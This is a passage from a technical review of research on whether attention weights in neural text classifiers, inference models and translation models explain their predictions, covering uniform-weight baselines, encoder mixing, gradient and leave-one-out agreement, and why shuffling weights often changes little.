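Vashishth and colleagues trace the difference between tasks to the formula for the weights. In a single-sequence task there is no query, and the score of a position is

vᵀ tanh(Whₜ + b)

where v, W and b are learned parameters. The score therefore depends only on the hidden state that the weight will multiply. This resembles a gate, a common network component that computes a multiplier from a vector and applies it to the same vector, so that more or less of it passes through. Vashishth and colleagues start from a general formula for gates,

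h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

where ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication and σ turns the scores g(X) into multipliers between 0 and 1. If f leaves X unchanged, g is the scoring function above and a softmax replaces σ, the result is the weighted hidden states of an attention layer. They conclude that the weights in single-sequence tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and so do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

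Replacing σ with a softmax matters because ordinary gates open and close independently, while attention weights must sum to 1. But even if attention resembles gating, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a gate determines how much of a hidden state reaches the final layer. When a weight is close to zero, the final layer receives almost nothing from that position, whatever formula produced the weight. The invented hockey classifier had no query either, yet its weight of 0.95 on "goalie" still explained where its confidence came from.

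The argument would also rule out attention as an explanation in pair-sequence tasks. There the score is vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), where the query Q comes from the second text. Q is fixed within any one example, so W₂Q is a constant that can take the place of b, and the attention layer is again a gate, with an offset that depends on the second text. A heatmap always shows a single example, so if being a gate prevented a weight from explaining a prediction, it would do so here too.

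The proposition is better at explaining why single-sequence tasks seldom require attention. If a word's importance depends only on its hidden state, the encoder can do most of the gating by producing small hidden states for unimportant words. An encoder that processes a passage without the question cannot do this, because which words matter depends on the question. The same limitation applies to the lists of keys and values, since each item's hidden state is complete before the query arrives.

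### Losses on two-text tasks and translation

Vashishth and colleagues tested their proposition on tasks where the weights depend on something besides the hidden states. For natural language inference they used SNLI and MultiNLI, which draws on more kinds of text, such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. For question answering they used CNN and three bAbI tasks, which require one, two and three supporting facts respectively. They also trained English-to-German translation models on Multi30k, a collection of image descriptions, and on News Commentary.

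The table gives the scores after subtracting the reported losses. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, test time | Shuffled, test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
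| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Multi30k (BLEU) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary (BLEU) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Vashishth and colleagues report that retraining with uniform weights lowered performance by a relative 49.5 per cent on pair-sequence tasks and 51.2 per cent on translation, averaged over their architectures. For single-sequence tasks they report a loss of 0.1 per cent, but the figure calculated from their results table is about 0.6 per cent. Random weights did about as badly as uniform ones. The researchers also compared removing the most heavily weighted hidden state with removing a random one. The difference in effect was small on single-sequence tasks, even when the two states' weights differed greatly, and substantial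 on the other tasks.

The translation results are good evidence that selection matters. A translation model produces one word at a time, and at each step its decoder receives a new weighted average of the source sentence, along with its own previous state and the previous word. With uniform weights, the decoder still receives the whole source sentence, but the average is the same at every step, so it cannot focus on the part it is about to translate. The BLEU score falls by about a third on Multi30k and by more than two thirds on News Commentary. Multi30k consists of image descriptions, which tend to be short, and this may be why its score falls less.

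### What the human judges saw

Vashishth and colleagues then asked people to judge the weights on IMDB and bAbI. For each dataset, they mixed 100 examples showing the original weights with 100 showing shuffled weights. Annotators decided whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.82 on bAbI.

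| Dataset and weights | Top words judged relevant | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, original | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% |

The original weights looked sensible on both datasets, but only the bAbI model depended on them to answer correctly. Vashishth and colleagues infer that attention reflects the model's reasoning in pair-sequence tasks but does not explain the prediction in single-sequence tasks.

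The judgements concern plausibility, because the annotators could see which words had high weights but not what the model did with them. Combining the judgements with the model's predictions gives more useful evidence. Among the shuffled bAbI examples, the model was right in about 43 per cent of the cases where the top words happened to remain relevant and in 19 per cent of the others. On IMDB the figures were 79 and 85 per cent, so the relevance of the top words made no clear difference. The groups with relevant words are small, about 22 examples for bAbI and 12 for IMDB, but the contrast between the two datasets is in the same direction as in the totals.

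IMDB weights may still explain something, since a review can keep its classification while its predicted probability changes a great deal. Vashishth and colleagues also cite a review that calls a film great and then says it is "too bad" that nobody can get it on home video. The words "great", "too" and "bad" received the highest weights despite expressing opposite sentiments, which Vashishth and colleagues take as a sign of gating. But attention weights don't show whether a word makes the prediction more positive or more negative, with or without a query.

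### Uniform weights can remove the second text

The pair-sequence results have a more serious problem, which follows from the equations that Vashishth and colleagues give for their models. Let x be the text whose words receive the weights and y the text that supplies the query. The classifier receives only

c = Σₜ αₜhₜˣ

where the hidden states hₜˣ come from x alone. The second text y can therefore influence the prediction only by changing the weights. If every weight is 1/T, c is the plain average of x, and the classifier has no information about y. The uniform baseline has lost an entire input as well as the ability to select.

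For SNLI, x is the premise and y is the hypothesis. The uniform baseline must decide whether a hypothesis follows from the premise without access to the hypothesis, and its accuracy of 33.9 per cent is what one would expect from guessing among three labels. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes how crowdworkers received an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Nearly every premise therefore occurs equally often with all three labels, so the premise alone is little help in predicting the label.

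*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows the same thing with the texts reversed. In an artificial version of SNLI, every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, so no classifier that receives only the hypothesis can beat chance. A classifier that also received the premise could score perfectly, because the premise contains the label. So when a classifier fails with one text missing, the task may still be of any difficulty, even trivial, with both texts present.

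The other scores fit this reading. On MultiNLI the uniform baseline reaches 34.5 per cent, close to the 35 to 36 per cent available from always choosing the most common label. Vashishth and colleagues also tested an architecture in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. It scored 78.1 per cent on SNLI with learned weights and exactly 33.9 per cent with uniform ones. If its classifier had received the hypothesis by any other route, it should have done much better with uniform weights. This is an inference from the equations and the scores, and checking the code could settle the question. Vashishth and colleagues instead attribute the losses to attention itself.

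The question-answering results raise the same problem. Vashishth and colleagues describe attention over the question, whereas Jain and Wallace applied it to the passage, but in either case the uniform baseline gets only one of the two texts. If the missing text is the question, a model can still guess a prominent name from the news article or a place mentioned in the story. That could account for the baseline's 33 per cent on CNN and about 50 per cent on the simpler bAbI tasks. Some of the drop in accuracy surely comes from the missing question, and the experiment cannot separate this from the drop caused by losing the ability to select.

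The flaw can affect what the weights represent as well as the size of the losses. If the hypothesis reaches the classifier only through the weights, training may make them indicate what the hypothesis contains instead of which premise words matter. Suppose a model puts its weight on the first word of the premise when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and on the last word otherwise. The encoder can mark each hidden state with its position, so the final layer can recognise which word dominates the average and predict contradiction when it is the first. Shuffling the weights would ruin this model's predictions. Yet a heatmap over the premise would highlight words irrelevant to the answer, because the decisive word is in the hypothesis. The large losses on SNLI therefore show that the weights carry necessary information, but not that they mark the relevant words.

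Nobody has shown that Vashishth and colleagues' models used such a code, and human judgements suggest that the weights fell on sensible words, at least on bAbI. But the general risk is real. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* reports that training sometimes produces attention models that are accurate but not interpretable, even on classification tasks where the answer depends on only one segment of the input, which seem to call for selection.

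### A fairer baseline for two texts

The accuracy of classifiers that receive only the hypothesis gives an idea of how much the premise contributes. Poliak and colleagues encoded the hypothesis with a BiLSTM, max-pooled the outputs over all positions, and passed the result to an MLP. The model scored 69.0 per cent on SNLI and about 55 per cent on MultiNLI. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that ELECTRA-small, a pre-trained transformer, scores 69.4 per cent on SNLI with only the hypothesis and 88.3 per cent with both texts.

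These scores are possible because the crowdworkers left patterns in what they wrote. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) attributes these patterns to how the task was presented to them. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is a vaguer statement about how many people are there, and the neutral one adds that she is providing for her family. A classifier that treats the hypothesis as an unordered collection of words and word pairs can learn these patterns, and it did far better than always choosing the most common label. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

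A hypothesis-only classifier thus scores 35 points above the uniform baseline on SNLI and less than 7 points below the attention model. The architectures differ, so the exact gaps mean little. But most of the 41.8 points that Vashishth and colleagues' model lost could come from the missing hypothesis, which is useful even without attention over the premise.

A fairer baseline would give the classifier both texts directly:

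ŷ = softmax(MLP([c ; hʸ]))

Here hʸ is a summary of the second text, such as its encoder's final hidden state, and the brackets join the two vectors end to end. The researcher trains this model once with learned weights and once with uniform ones. Both versions receive the same information, so a difference between them reflects the value of weighting the words of x according to y. Such designs are familiar, and Poliak and colleagues describe the typical inference model as one that encodes both sentences for the classifier. But the attention layer's equations alone do not show whether the classifier also receives hʸ. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) uses the same kind of pair-sequence attention, with the last hidden state of the second text as the query, so anyone using a uniform baseline for that model would need to check whether its classifier receives the second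 text directly.

The MLP is essential because a single linear layer on the joined vectors would score each label by adding one amount from the premise to another from the hypothesis. The premise "The man is asleep" would then add the same amount to the contradiction score whether the hypothesis was "He is awake" or "He is resting". Such a baseline could fail because it cannot compare the texts, and the researcher might wrongly blame the uniform weights. In the transitive inference task, uniform attention was sufficient only because an MLP followed it.

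On SNLI, a researcher should also report the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model, since it shows how much of the score requires no comparison of the two texts. With the attention model still at 75.7 per cent, selection would add less than two points if the uniform model with both texts reached 74 per cent, but almost seven if it reached only 69.

Selection probably matters more in question answering. CNN articles are long and often mention many names, and an average over a whole article would have to preserve enough about each name to answer any question about the article. The shortest bAbI stories are closer to the lists of four items that uniform attention could handle, so a baseline that receives the question might do well on them.

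## What does an attention weight refer to after an encoder has mixed the words?

Even when a model depends heavily on its attention weights, we may learn little about a word from the weight at its position, because a contextual encoder builds every hidden state from several words.

### How one word reaches another word's hidden state

The two LSTMs of a BiLSTM, one for each direction, each keep a memory vector rₜ and update it at every word:

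rₜ = fₜ ⊙ rₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(rₜ)

Here gₜ is new content, and the gates f, i and o are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all four from the current word and its own previous output. f determines how much of the old memory remains, i how much new content enters, and o how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. If one component of f stays at 0.95, 86 per cent of what was added to that component of the memory at a given word remains three words later.

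In "the film was dull", the right-to-left LSTM starts with "dull" and reaches "the" three steps later. The encoder joins the outputs of the two directions, so the hidden state at "the" can contain a lot of information about "dull". A weight on "the" can therefore add information about "dull" to the average.

Mixing has a purpose. In "not dull", the hidden state at "dull" can register the negation, which a word-by-word encoder cannot do.

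An invented example shows how mixing affects a test of attention. The evidence at position t is aₜ = θ·hₜ, and negative values count towards a negative review. The total is z = Σₜ αₜaₜ, and the probability of a positive review is σ(z).

| | the | film | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Evidence without mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Evidence with mixing | −2.5 | −2.6 | −2.7 | −3.0 |

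Without mixing, the total is 0.7 × (−4) = −2.8, and the probability of a positive review is about 0.06. If "the" and "dull" swap weights, the total rises to 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 and the probability to 0.40. The prediction therefore depends on which word gets the large weight.

With mixing, the swap changes the total from −2.88 to −2.58, so the probability only moves from 0.05 to 0.07. As this test suggests, the weights hardly matter in this model, because the four hidden states carry similar evidence. But the test doesn't show that "dull" hardly matters. If the evidence at the other three positions came from "dull" through the right-to-left LSTM, the whole total depends on that word. About a quarter of the total enters through the weights on "the", "film" and "was".

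### How far trained encoders mix words

Meister, Lazov and colleagues measured the mixing directly in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). For each hidden state, they computed how strongly its magnitude responds to a small change in each input word, then divided the entropy of these influences by the maximum possible entropy. A value of 0 means one word has all the influence, and 1 means every word has equal influence.

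For a BiLSTM with ordinary softmax attention, the mean normalized entropy was 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. In a text of average length, the same entropy would result from about 40 equally influential words out of 179 on IMDB, 35 of 115 on 20 Newsgroups and 15 of 19 on SST. The measure is limited because a word may change a part of the hidden state that the final layer ignores. Still, a typical hidden state on SST seems to respond to most of the sentence.

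Meister and colleagues also found that, in every model they tested, attention weights agreed notably better with the gradient-based importance of hidden states than with that of words. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, did not help. The BiLSTM's entropies stayed between 0.68 and 0.91. Sparse weights pick out fewer hidden states, but each state still draws on many words. On IMDB, attention agreed less with the importance of words as the weights became sparser.

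Transformer layers also mix words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) objects that heatmaps present attention between these mixtures as attention between individual words. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that each position still represents its own token.

### Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders

If mixing explains why attention agrees poorly with other measures of importance, the agreement should improve with an encoder that does not mix words. Jain and Wallace tested this with a non-contextual encoder that passes each word's embedding through one linear layer and sets negative results to zero. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients for this encoder, and how much it exceeds the value for the BiLSTM. Slashes again separate classes or subtasks.

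| Dataset | τ with gradients, word-by-word encoder | Increase over the BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
| IMDB | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.29 |
| ADR Tweets | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| AG News | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.40 |
| Diabetes | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| Anemia | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.38 |
| CNN | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| bAbI | 0.66 / 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.67 / 0.46 |
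| SNLI | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.13 |

The correlation rises on every dataset. For the first class of 20 Newsgroups, which had the weakest agreement under a BiLSTM, it rises from 0.08 to 0.65, in line with the other datasets. Agreement with leave-one-out scores also improves, by about 0.375 on average.

The two encoders performed about equally well on text classification, so the comparison there is between models of similar quality. On question answering, the word-by-word encoder did much worse. The highest correlation in the table, 0.84 on the second bAbI task, therefore comes from a model that often answers wrongly.

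### Part of the agreement is built in

Jain and Wallace calculated their gradients with the attention weights held fixed. For the word-by-word encoder, only hₜ depends on word t, so the derivative of the total with respect to that word is

∂z/∂xₜ = αₜdₜ, where dₜ = θ·(∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

Here dₜ is how strongly the evidence at position t responds to its word. The sigmoid multiplies every derivative in a text by the same number, ŷ(1 − ŷ), which doesn't affect their order. Ranking the words by gradient therefore means ranking them by αₜ|dₜ|, so the experiment compares a ranking by αₜ with a ranking by αₜ|dₜ|, and both include the attention weight.

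This alone can produce a high correlation. Take two words whose weights differ by a factor of five and whose |dₜ| differ by a factor of two. The gradients will put them in the same order as the weights, whichever word has the larger |dₜ|. Now suppose the weights are unrelated to the dₜ, and let p be the share of word pairs in which the weights differ by the larger factor. All of those pairs agree automatically, and half of the others agree by luck. Then

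τ = (1 + p)/2 − (1 − p)/2 = p

A τ of 0.65 could thus come from weights that contain no information about which words provide evidence, if the weights differ by the larger factor in 65 per cent of pairs. Nobody has shown that this happened in the experiment, but the correlation does not rule it out.

Holding the attention weights fixed isn't the cause. If the gradient also passes through the softmax, the derivative for a single-sequence task becomes

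dz/dxₜ = αₜ[dₜ + uₜ(aₜ − z)]

where uₜ is how fast the attention score φ at position t changes with the word. The weight is still a factor of the whole expression.

With a BiLSTM, word t influences every hidden state, and the derivative with fixed weights is

∂z/∂xₜ = Σₛ αₛ θ·(∂hₛ/∂xₜ)

The word's own weight now appears in only one of T terms. Part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.65 therefore comes from the form of the two derivatives, not from anything either model learned in training.

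Researchers still treat attention weights as fixed when they calculate gradients. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) does this for language models, on the ground that the results look more plausible. Its stated aim is to show what information attention moves while ignoring how the model arrived at the weights. For a component that continues the pattern "A B … A" with another B, the method would highlight only the first B, although all three tokens play a role.

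### How far leave-one-out scores escape the problem

Jain and Wallace note that leave-one-out scores don't have the complication of frozen attention, because the model runs again without the word and computes new weights. With a word-by-word encoder, however, the new weights are only the old ones rescaled. The other hidden states and their attention scores stay the same, so each remaining weight is divided by 1 − αₜ, and the total changes by

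z − z₋ₜ = αₜ(aₜ − z) / (1 − αₜ)

where z₋ₜ is the total without word t. In the unmixed example, deleting "dull" moves the total from −2.8 to 0, and deleting "the" moves it from −2.8 to −3.11. The attention weight is a factor again, now as αₜ/(1 − αₜ), which also grows with αₜ. The other factor is how far the evidence lies from the total. Large weights therefore tend to go with large leave-one-out scores even if attention has picked its words arbitrarily.

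With a BiLSTM, deleting a word can change every hidden state and every attention score, so the word's weight no longer factors out. Leave-one-out scores therefore avoid the built-in correlation with attention weights when the encoder is contextual, but not when it is simple. The average difference of 0.375 has the same defect as the difference in gradients.

The comparison still supports the claim that the encoder matters, because in the simple model a weight scales the effect of its word, and mixing breaks this link. But the high correlations are weak evidence that attention identified the important words, since arbitrary weights could also have produced them.

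Jain and Wallace considered the objection that a long tail of irrelevant words in random order might lower τ. They replied that this noise should then lower τ for the simple encoder too. But for that encoder, the common factor αₜ helps to put even irrelevant words in the same order in both rankings. The tail could therefore lower τ for the BiLSTM and leave it high for the simple encoder, so the simple encoder's results answer the objection less well than Jain and Wallace hoped.

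One can estimate the built-in part by repeating the measurement on a network with randomised parameters. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports this check for neural networks that plan delivery routes, comparing explanations of each trained network with explanations of its randomised version. Every trained network did better than its randomised version, but the margin was smaller for the attention encoder than for encoders that pass messages along a graph. The paper concludes that part of the attention encoder's apparent importance pattern comes from its architecture.

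### Removing hidden states until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter, regardless of which words those states represent. They set some of a trained model's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran only the final layer. The rescaling keeps the weighted average of the hidden states from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training.

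They used four datasets with five or ten classes: topics of questions on Yahoo Answers, and ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models applied attention once, over all words. Others applied it to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences, and for these the experiment changed only the sentence weights. Each design came with three encoders:

- a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole sequence
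- a convolutional encoder, which combines each position with at most two neighbours on either side
- no encoder, so that attention applies directly to the embeddings

For the models with one attention layer, leaving out the encoder cost between 3.2 and 6.4 points of accuracy compared with the recurrent version.

They first removed one weight at a time. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. These models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences, yet in 84 to 90 per cent of texts neither removal changed the predicted class.

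They then removed hidden states in order, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. With recurrent encoders over words, they had to remove a large fraction of the weights. The convolutional models changed their decisions much sooner, and without an encoder the fraction fell sharply again. In the Amazon model without an encoder, only 0.5 to 12.4 per cent of reviews, depending on the ranking, needed more than half of their weights removed. The contrast between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much weaker for attention over sentences, probably because a few neighbouring sentences already make up much of a text.

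Serrano and Smith take this as evidence that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states. They also cite earlier machine translation work by Koehn and Knowles, in which recurrent encoders shifted a word's signal so that attention pointed to the position next to the expected one.

The fraction removed depends on how fragile the model is, as well as on how good the attention weights are. Models without an encoder were more fragile, since in most cases their decisions changed sooner even when weights were removed in random order. Comparing rankings is more informative. One alternative ranks weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, which indicates how much the prediction would change if that weight grew. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking beat the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as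 it lost on. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

A third ranking multiplied the weight by the gradient and was often the most efficient, with or without an encoder. This may be because each hidden state contributes αₜaₜ to the total, so the weight is only one of two factors.

In the models with one attention layer and no encoder, setting a word's weight to zero and rescaling the others is the same as deleting the word, so the result applies to words as well as hidden states. With a recurrent encoder, the two operations differ because the hidden states at other positions still contain information about the word.

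### Informative hidden states and uninformative words

The BiLSTM can even look like the best encoder for attention in a test that examines only hidden states. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output, or how much one can learn about the output from a hidden state. Wen and colleagues collected the most heavily weighted hidden state of every test text, then the second most heavily weighted, and so on. They sorted the hidden states into clusters and estimated the mutual information for each rank. They then used a weighted version of Kendall's τ, which counts the top ranks most, to test whether the mutual information fell along with the weights.

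With additive attention, τ averaged 0.92 for a BiLSTM and 0.88 for a convolutional encoder. The average over all three encoders was 0.80, which implies about 0.60 for the third, a word-by-word MLP, if each encoder counts equally. Jain and Wallace found the reverse order. The results are compatible because Wen and colleagues compared the weights with the importance of hidden states, while Jain and Wallace used the importance of input words. A BiLSTM's hidden state may be very informative about the output because it contains information from the whole text. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not connected the weights to the input words.

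Their τ also describes the whole test set, so it can be high even if attention often misorders the hidden states within a single text. And a hidden state that dominates the weighted average will share information with the output partly because the model computes the output from that average.

They also used a method from Wiegreffe and Pinter to train models that imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On AG News, the weights reached a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.664 from the originals, close to the maximum of about 0.69, while the predictions differed by a total variation distance of only 0.009. The correlation between weights and mutual information fell by just 0.05, because the large weights had moved to other positions and the hidden states there were now the informative ones. The encoder seems to have put the information at the positions with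 large new weights, which Meister and colleagues also suspected of models trained this way.

If a hidden state can contain information from any word, large weights may fall on words that look irrelevant. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2021) examined a BiLSTM for natural language inference on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. Most of the attention went to punctuation and stop words such as articles.

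They also built a simple substitute for human highlights, which marks content words that resemble words in the other sentence. They measured how well attention and the human highlights each matched this substitute, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For most of the thresholds reported, attention scored 0.52 to 0.57 and the human highlights scored 0.63 to 0.65.

These results concern plausibility and don't show that the weights were unfaithful, because a weight on "the" may have brought in information about a neighbouring noun. The study tested only one type of encoder, so it cannot show that mixing scattered the weights. Another possible cause is that the classifier also received a summary of each sentence that bypassed the attention layer, so the model may have had little need for informative weights.

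In a related study, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained BiLSTM models with added incentives for plausible attention and did conclude that the encoder's deep contextualisation harms plausibility. One incentive rewarded concentrated weights. When this incentive was strong, the model attended to a single word in each sentence of an e-SNLI example, "with" in the premise and "rug" in the hypothesis. The F-score over the whole dataset fell only from 0.815 to about 0.793. If the weights were similarly concentrated on other examples, the hidden states at words like "with" must have contained much of the information about the premise that the classifier needed.

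### How attention learns where to point

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes training in two stages. At first the attention weights are nearly uniform, and the model learns from co-occurrence which words go with which answers. Attention then shifts to the positions that already provide evidence for the right answer.

In the standard classifier, raising the attention score at position t changes the total z at the rate αₜ(aₜ − z), where αₜ is the attention weight and aₜ the evidence at that position. For a positive text, training therefore raises the score wherever the evidence is above the current total and lowers it wherever the evidence is below. If every position has the same evidence, this rate is zero everywhere, and the attention scores get no training signal.

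Snell and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with the attention weights fixed at uniform and recording how strongly each hidden state, on its own, supported the right label. They then checked whether the position with the highest attention weight in a normally trained model was among the top 5 per cent of positions in the uniform model by that measure.

| Dataset | Top attention position among the uniform model's top 5% | Expected by chance |
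|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 65% | 5% |
| IMDB | 53% | 5% |
| AG News | 39% | 6% |
| SST | 20% | 8% |

So a model that never learned any attention weights often predicts which positions another model will attend to most. The words with the largest gradients also tended to lie where the uniform model found the most evidence. This gives attention and gradients a common cause and suggests that their agreement doesn't come only from the algebra of the simple encoder. It also explains how learned weights can look sensible on 20 Newsgroups, where uniform weights perform almost as well.

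To test the reverse, they trained a translation-style model to copy sequences that always contained the same 40 words in different orders. Every input word appeared with every output word, so co-occurrence was no help. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn the task. When each sequence instead contained 40 words drawn from a vocabulary of 60, all runs succeeded. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing the early gradients of a transformer with one attention layer. The model learns to attend to tokens whose contribution already improves the prediction.

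The two-stage account assumes that the evidence from a word stays at that word's position. Snell and colleagues accept that this is only an approximation, and constructed a case where it fails. Each input was a sequence of 40 numbers, and the answer was positive if the sequence contained the keyword, the number 1. They trained an LSTM classifier with uniform weights and tracked the evidence at each position. Early in training, the evidence was strongest at the keyword and next strongest one position later. After prolonged training, the last position had by far the most evidence, and the keyword's position had no more than average.

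The task is artificial, and ordinary training does not keep the weights uniform for so long. But if attention had started to learn that late, the same gradient would have shifted it towards the last position, whatever number was there.

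## Why can attention weights be shuffled with little effect on the prediction?

The final layer of the standard classifier receives a weighted average of the hidden states, and an average of similar vectors hardly depends on the weights. Suppose a researcher replaces the attention weights αₜ with βₜ and leaves the hidden states unchanged. Both sets of weights add up to one, so the differences βₜ − αₜ add up to zero. The plain mean of the hidden states, h̄, can therefore be subtracted from each hidden state without affecting the result. If z is the total evidence before the change and z′ the total after it,

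z′ − z = Σₜ (βₜ − αₜ) θ·(hₜ − h̄)

Anything the hidden states have in common cancels out, so the effect of shuffling the weights depends only on how far each hidden state deviates from the mean in the direction θ that the final layer uses.

The absolute differences between the two sets of weights add up to twice their total variation distance (TVD), which here compares weights instead of predictions. The change in the total is therefore limited:

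|z′ − z| ≤ 2 · TVD(α, β) · maxₜ |θ·(hₜ − h̄)|

With more than two classes, the same limit applies to each class score with its own θ.

Suppose a text has two words with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and θ is (1, 0), so the evidence from a hidden state is its first number. Swapping the weights gives a TVD of 0.8. If the hidden states are (4, 3) and (3, 4), their evidence is 4 and 3, and each deviates from the mean by 0.5. The limit on the change in the total is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The total falls by that much, from 3.9 to 3.1, and the probability only moves from 0.98 to 0.96. If the second hidden state is (−3, 4) instead, the deviations are 3.5 and the limit is 5.6. The total falls from 3.3 to −2.3, and the probability from 0.96 to 0.09.

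Research on approximating attention gives similar limits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) prove that when a model keeps only its k largest weights and rescales them, the weighted average moves by at most 2C times the TVD, where C is the length of the longest vector in the average. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the same limit for any change of weights. The limit is loose when the vectors are long but alike. For the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) and a TVD of 0.8, the limit is 8, but the average moves by only 1.13.

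*Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) gives a tighter bound. The total weight removed from some positions equals the total added to others, and both equal the TVD. The weighted average therefore moves by at most the TVD times the largest distance between any two vectors. Similarly, the classifier's total changes by at most the TVD times the gap between the highest and lowest evidence.

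### What a random shuffle does

A shuffle usually changes the prediction less than the worst case would. Averaged over all possible shuffles, each position's weight is 1/T, so the average total is θ·h̄, the total under uniform weights. Shuffling therefore tends to move the prediction towards the one uniform weights would give, and it has little effect when the learned weights already give a total close to θ·h̄.

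Shuffling attention weights can have little effect when the weights are nearly uniform, even if the hidden states differ greatly. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that with scaled dot-product attention, their F1 scores stayed the same whatever they did to the weights, because training had always produced uniform ones. They fixed this by initializing the query with larger random values. Without this change, they could have mistaken an attention layer that had learned nothing for one whose weights did not matter.

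Converting the total to a probability can also hide a change. A fall of 2 in the total lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50 if the total starts at 2, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 if it starts at 6. If a model is very confident, shuffling may therefore change the total a lot even when the median change in probability is small.

### Conicity

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, by Akash Kumar Mohankumar and colleagues, attributes the weak effect of shuffling to similar hidden states. It measures the similarity with conicity, the average cosine between the hidden states and their mean:

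conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For (4, 3) and (3, 4), the mean is (3.5, 3.5) and each vector's cosine with the mean is 24.5 / (5 × 4.95), so the conicity is 0.99. For (4, 3) and (−3, 4), the mean is (0.5, 3.5) and the conicity is 0.71.

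Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of 0.71 because each makes up half of the mean it is compared with. For T such vectors, the conicity is 1/√T, so the reference value should depend on the length of the text. It is about 0.23 for an SST sentence of 19 words and 0.02 for a discharge summary of 1,858 words. Mohankumar and colleagues found nearly the same values, 0.25 and 0.02, for vectors pointing in random directions.

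The hidden states of their unidirectional LSTM were much more alike. Average conicity ranged from 0.43 on the bAbI task with three supporting facts to 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and the drug-reaction tweets.

Conicity is only a rough guide to the effect of changing weights, because it ignores the lengths of the hidden states and the direction that the classifier uses. The vectors (4, 3) and (0.4, 0.3) point in the same direction, so their conicity is 1, but their evidence is 4 and 0.4, and swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.68. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a conicity of only 0.20, but their evidence is 1 in both cases, so changing the weights can't affect the prediction. Conicity therefore ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) applies a similar measure to transformers and first rescales every vector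 to length one, so the measure also misses differences in length.

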